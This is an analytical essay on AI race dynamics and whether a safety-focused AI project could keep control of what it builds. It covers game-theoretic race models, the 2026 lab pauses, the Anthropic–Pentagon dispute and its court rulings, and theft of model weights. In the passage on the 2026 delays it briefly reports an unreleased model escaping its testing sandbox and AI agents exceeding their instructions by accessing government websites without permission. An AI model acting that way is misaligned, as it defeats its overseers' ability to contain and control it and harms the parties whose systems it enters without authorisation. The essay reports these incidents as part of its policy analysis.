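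Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower can let it win, which is worth

*s*(1 − *e*)

to the follower. Or the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with that probability, so overtaking is worth just under

*s* − Δ.

The follower stays behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *se* ≤ Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses

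*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.25, it can maintain a safety level of 0.8, and the risk falls to 20 per cent. The follower then gets an expected payoff of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 by letting the leader win, and could not get more by overtaking.

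The lead can also be measured in months. Going from no precautions to total safety lowers a team's score by one unit, so Δ is the lead divided by the time that full precautions take. If they take a year, a three-month lead is 0.25. If they take a month, the same lead allows total safety however hostile the follower is. If Yudkowsky had been right in 2001 that precautions would take less than a tenth of the programmers' hours, a modest lead would have been enough. Nobody knows how long full precautions would take, although the fourth premise depends on that more than on anything else in the model.

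### More teams and more information

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and so, surprisingly, does more information. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than willingness to take risks. For an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
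|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

When teams know nothing about capabilities, each of *n* teams has a 1 in *n* chance of winning. Cutting safety improves a team's chance but makes its AI more dangerous if it wins. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about the danger of its own AI, while the advantage from a small cut stays the same. When capabilities are public, extra teams instead reduce safety by narrowing the average gap between the best two, which is μ/3 with two teams and μ/6 with five.

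Knowing each other's capabilities makes a race between nearly equal teams more dangerous, because each team can see how small a cut in safety precautions would put it ahead, and each has to answer the other's cuts. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell that a slight cut would win the race. But if enmity is low and skill matters little, the race can be safer when every team's capability is public than when each team knows only its own. Adding teams can also make the race safer if skill matters a great deal and capabilities are private, because a weak team that takes large risks is then less likely to win.

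Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams build trust, share discoveries and merge. But merging also concentrates power, which is partly why Sam Altman and Greg Brockman defend competition in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. A company has an obvious interest in defending competition over merging with its rivals, but Armstrong and colleagues' model can't settle which is better, because it includes the harm of domination by the winner only as part of the losers' enmity.

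### A careful project against an army

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that every team has the same enmity, but the derivation still works if enmity differs between teams. The formula uses the follower's enmity, because the leader only needs to make overtaking unattractive to the follower. Suppose a careful project leads an army by 0.2. If the army thinks losing would be as bad as a disaster, the project can win only by accepting an 80 per cent risk of disaster, even if it has no enmity towards the army. If the army's enmity is 0.25, the project can reduce the risk to 20 per cent.

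The project cannot decide by itself how careful to be. It can be more cautious if the army has less to fear from its success. But the plan's last premise is that the winner can stop everybody else. If rivals expect the project to disarm them, they have a strong reason to take risks to beat it, and the project then has to take more risks itself.

The project's own enmity affects whether it should race at all. If it withdraws, the army has no rival and can take full precautions, so the project gets 1 minus its own enmity. If it stays in the race against an army with full enmity, it gets 0.2. A project that places the army's victory halfway between success and disaster should therefore withdraw, since 0.5 is more than 0.2. But a project that thinks the army's victory is as bad as disaster gets nothing by withdrawing, so it will stay in for any chance of success. It would run an 80 or even 99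 per cent risk of disaster and still be acting reasonably on its own values, though anybody who would rather live under the army's AI than suffer the disaster would want it to withdraw.

Now suppose the army is ahead by 0.2. The army's caution then depends on the project's enmity. If the project thinks the army's victory would be as bad as a disaster, the army can choose a safety level no higher than 0.2 and still be sure of winning. If the project's enmity is 0.25, the army can go up to 0.8. The army wins in both cases, so the project's greater enmity only makes the army's AI four times as likely to cause a disaster. A project that flatly refuses to build anything unsafe, as Yudkowsky resolved to do, puts no such pressure on the army, provided the army believes the refusal.

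The case for withdrawing is weaker than these figures suggest, because the model assumes that any team can make its AI safe by going slowly enough. An army that does not know how to control its AI would be dangerous even without competitors. And if a careless company is close behind the army, the army will hurry even if the careful project withdraws.

### Waiting, luck and secrecy

Teams in the original model choose their safety level only once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can wait. In each period, either state may happen to learn more about the technology. It can then use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker one it understands better, or wait.

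A follower that is far behind or only moderately hostile will not use a risky version unless it catches up, so a large gap is safer than a small one. But a very hostile follower that is fairly close will use one because it has no other way to win, and the danger falls if it draws level. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a foot race, where a runner a little way back is the most tempted to cheat because leaving the course is the only way to win. Runners who are neck and neck have a good chance of winning fairly, and those far behind give up.

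In the original model, every increase in the lead allows more safety, but in this one a moderate lead over a bitter enemy can be worse than no lead. A careful project would therefore need to be very far ahead or have a less hostile rival.

People seem to behave much the same way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Their general attitude to risk did not by itself explain what they chose. A game with no real disaster is weak evidence about generals or chief executives, but it suggests that ordinary people can take such risks without being reckless by temperament.

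Safety research can also backfire. Stafford and colleagues show that making a technology somewhat safer may tempt states to use more powerful versions sooner, which can raise the total risk. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the total risk. Bitter enemies reach that point at a lower level of safety, because they are already inclined to use the dangerous versions and an improvement does less to encourage them. A project that publishes its safety methods should therefore expect rivals to use them partly to move faster.

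Luck matters too. In the original model the team with the highest score always wins, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gave the weaker side a chance. If one state's score is higher by *d*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. With *d* at 0.2, the stronger state wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 88 per cent if *m* is 10, and almost always if *m* is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety gains more. An intelligence explosion would make a race extremely decisive, since a few weeks might settle it. The belief that makes being first look so valuable is therefore also a reason to expect racers to take little care.

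Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that states that can see each other's capabilities may compete less, because they may discover that they are far apart. This benefit outweighs the danger of discovering that they are close, except in highly decisive races. A state that overestimates its rival takes needless risks. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and he privately urged the US government to delay the bomb for more calculations. The calculations were reassuring, but physicists kept worrying until the first test in 1945. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute part of the haste to uncertainty about Germany. They cite Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

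They also considered races in which the loser's AI, not just the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each side's care then protects the world less, because the other side's AI can still cause a disaster, so both sides are less careful. One example is an army that finishes second and switches on its AI anyway.

Racing also leaves less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as it knows how to handle AI more capable than any it has built. AI systems can help with safety research, but if developers replace each generation twice as fast, they have half as long to use it for that work. Even a company that never reduces the share of its effort devoted to safety will therefore have made less progress on safety when it reaches a given capability.

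### Whether self-interest could slow the race

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they cooperated. A state's payoff is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Pausing always lowers that payoff, so both states cut safety to the minimum. But the payoff doesn't include the harm from a disaster. The modelled states ignore safety because they care only about relative capability, and real states may not be like that.

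*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race that could end in disaster. Two firms that care only about profit choose how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves steadily, but more slowly than a firm moving at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

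Take the simplest version, in which the risk is constant whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety. Let *r* be the yearly rate at which profits grow if both firms race, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. Two equal firms do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing if the yearly risk of disaster is greater than

(1 − *g*)*r*.

In an invented example where racing makes profits grow by 20 per cent a year and developing AI safely is half as fast, the threshold risk is about 10 per cent a year. Above it, restraint is in both firms' interest, but they may still race, because at intermediate levels of risk each firm does what it expects the other to do. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the risk is high. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in countries' own interest.

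In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium with restraint, a firm that is ahead can advance a chosen distance beyond what is known to be safe, then stop until safety or its rival catches up. This is close to what the build-first plan needs. But stopping does not remove the danger at once, because the systems the firm has already built remain ahead of safety and can still cause a disaster.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. If a rival can see a firm's private models only after a delay, the firm can build a larger lead before the rival responds, so breaking the truce becomes more attractive. Armstrong and colleagues found that information was dangerous, but the teams in their model have no way to reward restraint, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and slow down together. This is a good argument for a real project to let outsiders inspect its unreleased models.

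Currie's draft thesis, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026), adds economic growth to the analysis of AI races. The leader can deter the follower by making everybody rich enough that a larger share of the wealth is no longer worth an extra risk of death. With enough of a lead, or enough trust between the teams, the winner can choose the level of risk that is best for society. In one example, the chance of survival is about 67 per cent with the necessary lead and 25 per cent with half of it. Even the supposedly best outcome, which most people would probably not call cautious, includes a one in three chance of extinction, because Currie's calculation weighs survival against greater consumption.

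### Months of lead and weeks of delay

Leads in AI development are short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Model releases fit this estimate. Between 18 November and 11 December 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model that led on some widely used tests. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023. These are gaps between released models, and a company may be further ahead with a model it has not released.

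In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it well. Suppose, generously, that one year would be enough for total safety. A three-month lead over another American company is then 0.25, and a six-month lead over a Chinese rival is 0.5. If the American rival's enmity is 0.25, the leader can be completely safe against it. If the Chinese rival's enmity is 1, the leader can reach a safety level of only 0.5. The Chinese rival therefore limits the leader's caution more, even though it is further behind. If total safety takes two years, the safety levels fall to 0.5 and 0.25.

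Developers have nevertheless delayed models. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic held back its first chatbot for more safety testing. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company in the world. The delay hurt Anthropic's business, but the company later reached the frontier.

The delays of 2026 went further, affecting training as well as release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment in which the company was testing it. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in September the company paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without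 permission. A week later OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

In November, Anthropic announced a pause in general releases. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first long stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and better protect its parameters from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. Johnson reports that Anthropic also limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, and planned to experiment with waiting two weeks before using such models to train new ones. These steps slow the company's research as well as its sales.

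Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, so Anthropic's delay was a significant sacrifice. But it came after OpenAI had paused too, and after Altman, Hassabis and Musk had supported a slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh's model would predict such a delay from firms that have begun to expect restraint from each other, and it is little evidence of how long Anthropic would wait if an army were catching up. Six weeks is also far less than the year or two that Amodei wants. It is too early to know whether either company lost its place in the race because of the delays, or how much safer they made its models.

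The companies doubt that they can go much further alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement that progress may soon need to slow, but that no single company is in a position to slow down by itself. Fortune (2026) reported that in July of that year more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, which was to admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's. He thought that limiting the speed of progress would require coordination among companies and eventually among countries, and that some of the coordination among companies would need government support to be legal. Fudenberg and Koh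 mention critics who fear that such intervention would mainly protect the profits of companies already at the frontier.

The timing of a delay matters as well as its length. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were so simple that researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, a careful project should save its lead and use it to slow down near the end, when its models are most informative. But he also says that AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026. If that continues, a project that delays in the final months will learn the most but also lose the most ground.

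Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". The aim is to show that responsible practices are possible and to use something like market pressure to make other companies adopt them. In November he wrote that this did not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". The strategy makes sense in the race model because if every team raises its safety level by the same amount, their order does not change and nobody loses by being careful. But it does not help against a team that ignores the example.

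### Whether talk of a race lowers standards

All of this reasoning assumes that there is a race, and some critics think that talk of a race itself causes much of the harm. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations use a supposed arms race with China to justify lower safety standards, especially in military systems. This could become a self-fulfilling prophecy if the United States weakens its own defences by filling them with unreliable AI that its adversaries can exploit.

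Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped found the modern analysis of technological risk during the arms race with the Soviet Union. He proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He also thought that in a democracy, experts should measure risks, and the public and its representatives should decide which ones to accept. If American engineers could keep to strict limits while competing with the Soviet Union, rivalry with China is a poor excuse for abandoning such limits.

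There is good evidence for the complaint. For example, the Department of War has told its commanders to fear slowness more than imperfect alignment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the Trump administration as one of the critics who oppose regulation because it could mean losing ground to competitors. It also warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

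The race model shows how much harm a false alarm could do. Suppose a leader is 0.2 ahead of a rival whose enmity is 0.25, but the leader believes the enmity is 1. The leader will choose a safety level of 0.2 when it could have won with 0.8, which adds 60 percentage points to the risk of disaster. Anyone who exaggerates how hostile or how close a rival is, whether to win a contract or to defeat a law, pushes a leader towards this mistake.

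But an argument can still be sound when people misuse it. Armstrong and colleagues wrote about the race to reduce its danger, and they recommended trust and cooperation. In 2026, many of the people who talked most about competition were asking for a joint slowdown. Competition also affects companies whether or not anyone discusses it. Anthropic, for example, made some of its promises to delay depend on what its rivals do.

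Khlaaf and Myers West make a stronger argument about who should decide. In the race model, the leading team picks a level of risk for the whole world, based on its own values and its guess about one rival. Everyone else would suffer the disaster but has no say in the choice. A safety-focused project may choose more carefully than an army would, but if it accepts even a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe to stay ahead, it is exposing people without their consent to a risk that no nuclear regulator would allow.

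## Whether a government would leave the project alone

The fifth premise of the build-first plan is that a safety-focused project can keep control of what it builds. Even if the AI does exactly what its makers intend, the project could lose control of it to others, most likely a government.

Governments can take control of an AI project in many ways, from writing their own terms into a contract to taking ownership of the company. In 2026 the United States tried or threatened several of these against Anthropic, a safety-focused company, and court records document in unusual detail what happened when it refused.

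### Buying, excluding and compelling

The simplest way for a state to gain some control over a project is to become an important customer. The law largely leaves a government free to choose its suppliers and a company free to decline to sell. But a customer as big as the Pentagon can insist on its own terms, and a company that rejects them may lose the business to a rival. In January 2026, for example, the Pentagon ordered that its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes an "intimate relationship" between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on records that the news site The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

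A state can also punish a company that declines its terms. Two American laws let the secretary of defence exclude a supplier from sensitive systems as a "supply chain risk". Congress passed the first in 2010 out of concern that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The second, from 2018, covers "any person" who may sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. Lawyers dispute whether either law applies to an American company that openly insists on limits in its contract.

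The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, goes further. It lets the president require a company to accept government orders and fill them before its other work. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine and up to a year in prison. In 2020 President Trump used it to order ventilators from General Motors. The original act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953.

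Nobody has established how the Defense Production Act applies to an AI model. The Commerce Department's rules normally let a supplier reject an order if it does not supply the item or if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. An AI company could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. But the department can require the company to accept the order anyway, and judges might hesitate to overrule the department in wartime.

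The government could more easily defend an order to supply an existing model without contractual limits than an order to retrain the model to do things it refuses. Retraining would force the company's engineers to make something new that many of them might find objectionable, and the company could argue that this violated its freedom of speech. A similar dispute went unresolved in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone but dropped the case after finding another way into the phone.

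### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, apparently with few complaints. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. National security users had their own version of Claude, with a looser usage policy than the public's. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but the policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

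These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic relied on the military to follow them. Anthropic could not read the military's prompts, so it would probably not have known if an officer had used Claude for forbidden surveillance. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not alter the model or switch it off.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to the GenAI.mil website. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. Over the following months, Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law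 did not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that his many other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the department would be calling Claude too dangerous to use while treating it as too important to do without.

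Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

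On 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth made the formal designations, under both laws, the next day. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The measures quickly hurt Anthropic. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies stopped doing business with it. More than a hundred business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they stayed in force.

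### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on 9 March, because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 law. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the president's order, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under the 2010 law. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had unconstitutionally punished the company for criticising them, without first giving it a chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law's definition of a supply-chain risk and that Hegseth had no authority to order a boycott.

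The government changed its explanation during the case. Michael first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during a military operation. After Anthropic produced evidence that it could not do this, the government argued that the company might secretly train a future version to follow its own moral judgements. This second argument is a serious one, because training shapes what a model does, and an army that uses somebody else's model has to trust whoever trained it. But the same is true of every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it, and Michael did not explain in his memorandum why this testing was not enough.

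Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from punishment but did not require the Pentagon to remain its customer. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, still thought that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government. Commanders need to know that a tool will work, but a written limit that both sides know in advance causes little uncertainty, and these two limits had been in place for two years.

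The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government. In April it declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

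The majority read the 2018 law very broadly, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in court. To "manipulate" a system could mean simply to operate or control it skilfully, and to "deny" a function, simply to decline to allow it. Neither requires bad intentions, so the judges considered what Anthropic did, not why. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for people who commit sabotage by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

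Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Anthropic cannot access a model after delivering it, so such a failure would have to come from the model's training before delivery. The two limits in dispute were contract terms, so removing them would not have changed how the model behaved.

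The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Judge Gregory Katsas's argument for the majority that the Pentagon acted only when Amodei refused its contract term. He noted that Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding and the Pentagon had kept doing business with it. Negotiations had continued even after Amodei wrote a long essay in January calling for safeguards on AI weapons. Lin had pointed out that the Pentagon accepted the limits for two years, then punished Anthropic the day after Amodei made his objections public.

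Both accounts fit the dates, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a public criticism. If Lin is right, a company that refuses quietly may lose only its contract. Katsas's view is worse for a safety-focused project, because it means the government can lawfully blacklist a company just for refusing.

Neither case is necessarily over. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. It argued that the decision left American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.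 Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. The full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What the military did without Claude

The Pentagon replaced Claude quickly. Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other models, as Vincent reported. Everything on Maven, a Palantir system that helps the military analyse intelligence and find targets, had moved months earlier. Michael said Maven's users much preferred the newest versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either.

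Michael had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, so he had a motive to say the change had gone well. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. But the official was comparing Claude with a government website that could not build agents or connect to an inbox, so the comparison is weak evidence that Claude is a better model than its replacements. The switch took some effort. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon spent months testing an OpenAI product's security before approving it for unclassified work.

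Michael also said that depending on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. The Pentagon now plans to use several. If it does, the next company to refuse a demand will cause it less trouble than Anthropic did.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to a leaked memorandum cited in the San Francisco case, Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater". His company competed with OpenAI and had just lost the business, so he was not neutral. But even if OpenAI's safeguards were as good as Anthropic's, the military still had a frontier model for every use those safeguards allowed.

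Meanwhile, other officials wanted Anthropic's newest model. On 7 April the company announced that it would make Claude Mythos available for defending software against attack, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports from about that time that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos. That agency is part of the Department of War, which had called Anthropic a threat to national security weeks before.

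The case shows that a company can refuse a powerful government and survive. Anthropic kept both limits and went on to sell shares to the public in November. It could turn to independent courts, and most of its customers were not connected to the military. Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired officers and 149 former judges also filed briefs supporting it. A small project that depended on one government contract might have had to give in.

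The case does not show that a refusal keeps advanced AI from an army. It even suggests that Anthropic's rivals helped to protect it, because Hegseth could afford to expel a company when others were ready to take its place. Let *V* be the value to a government of the project's model, *A* the value of the best model it can get elsewhere, and *K* the cost of compulsion, including lawsuits, resignations and damage to the industry. The government gains by compelling the project if

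*V* − *A* > *K*.

When several companies are a few months apart, *V* − *A* is small. If one company has the only system that can do something vital, it could be enormous. The build-first plan is meant to put a safety-focused project in that position. The further ahead the project gets, the more a government gains by taking control of it. Anthropic's continued independence in a close race is therefore weak evidence that a government would leave a clear winner alone.

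### Secrecy orders and the cryptographers

A state can also try to control what a project tells other people. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, US patent officials can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency thinks publishing it would harm national security. Several thousand orders are in force. But the law applies to patent applications, so a company can avoid it by keeping its methods to itself and never seeking a patent.

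US law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out. Congress has passed nothing similar for AI, and the Constitution would probably not allow such a broad restriction on AI research. The government has more power over exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the parameters of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule.

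Hibbard expected governments to go much further, and claimed that they had seized cryptography research in the 1970s. If they had, they would probably do the same to a successful AI project. The US government did try to restrict cryptography research, but with mixed results.

In July 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency warned the main professional body for electrical engineers that its members might break arms-export law by discussing cryptography at international meetings. He said he was writing as a private citizen. In response, Stanford University's lawyers advised Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, to present his students' papers himself at a conference that autumn, because the university could more easily defend a tenured professor than a student. Hellman gave the talks, and nobody prosecuted him.

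The following year, the government placed secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and a voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and his colleagues had developed privately. It withdrew both orders within months, after a public outcry. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 1978 that using the export rules to stop scientists from publishing their own cryptographic ideas would be unconstitutional. By 1981 the security agency had settled for a voluntary arrangement in which researchers could send it their papers before publication.

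So Hibbard was wrong to say that governments seized the research, at least in the United States. But the government had more success with companies than with professors. At the agency's request, IBM kept secret a powerful method of breaking ciphers. It also accepted a shorter key for the cipher that became a national standard. Until about 2000, export rules also discouraged American companies from putting strong encryption in products they sold abroad.

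A frontier AI company is more like IBM than like Hellman. It wants government contracts and needs permits, electricity and imported chips, so officials can pressure it in many ways without issuing an order that a court could strike down. A small team working from a new theory would be harder to control if it was willing to publish, but publishing would also make its discovery available to every military in the world.

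### Ownership and control by degrees

Nationalisation, in which a state takes ownership of a company, is the most complete form of control. An American president probably cannot do it alone. In 1952 Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Congress could authorise a takeover, but the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners fair compensation, which would be very expensive for a company as valuable as Anthropic.

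A government can gain influence more cheaply by owning a small part of a company. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, largely in return for grants it had already promised. Two months earlier it had obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. A similar share in an AI company could let officials decide when the company's models are released or who can use them.

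In 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author, Ackerman, supported nationalising AI, while the policy analyst Adam Thierer opposed it. Nationalisation would put AI under officials voters can remove. A single public owner could also stop American companies from racing each other, leaving more time for precautions.

The argument for nationalisation is much weaker if the government itself is the danger. A state that owned the only frontier AI as well as the army would no longer need the cooperation of a company that could refuse. Employees could still object, but they would have no rival laboratory to join. Public ownership also does not guarantee caution, since the officials in charge might be the same ones who ordered the Pentagon to move quickly in January 2026. Nationalisation would be safer if courts and legislators could inspect the project and stop it, but the law would have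 to give them those powers before the government took over.

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, two researchers on AI governance, expect the government to take control gradually, through contracts, orders and rules but without ownership. They call this "soft nationalisation". It would be less expensive than a takeover and less likely to drive away the staff. Participants in the AIR-10 forecasting workshop also thought an outright takeover unlikely.

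In 2026, signs that the government was gradually taking control included its review of advanced models before release, the restrictions on Mythos and the accord with the industry. The review was voluntary, but a company that had seen the government blacklist a competitor may not have felt free to decline.

Soft nationalisation does not always defeat the purpose of a safety-focused project. Amodei has asked for government help to slow the race, and outside review could catch dangers that a company would rather overlook. The fifth premise fails when officials can make the project's AI serve a ruling faction or an army against everybody else. The Pentagon's demand was a step in that direction, because it would have let the department use Claude for anything the law had not yet forbidden.

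A project in China would have less protection. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and the courts answer to the Communist Party. A Chinese company that publicly refused the army could hardly expect a judge to suspend its punishment within weeks, as Lin did.

### Theft by a foreign state

A foreign government with no legal authority over the project could still steal its model. A model's parameters are a very large computer file, and a spy who copies it gets the product of an expensive training run without repeating the work. The owner still has the original and may never notice the theft. The thief needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than the owner needed to train it.

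In 2024, researchers at RAND identified 38 ways to steal a model's parameters, including hacking, bribing staff and tampering with hardware. They described five levels of security, from one that keeps out amateurs to one that would withstand the best efforts of the most capable states. They thought nobody could yet reach the highest level, and that doing so would probably take years of work and help from national security agencies.

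One useful defence is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold a model's parameters. If, for illustration, the model takes up one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte a second, copying all of it takes nearly 12 days, during which somebody may notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it strengthened its security for a new model. But it said that the new standard was not designed to stop sophisticated state attackers or insiders with special access.

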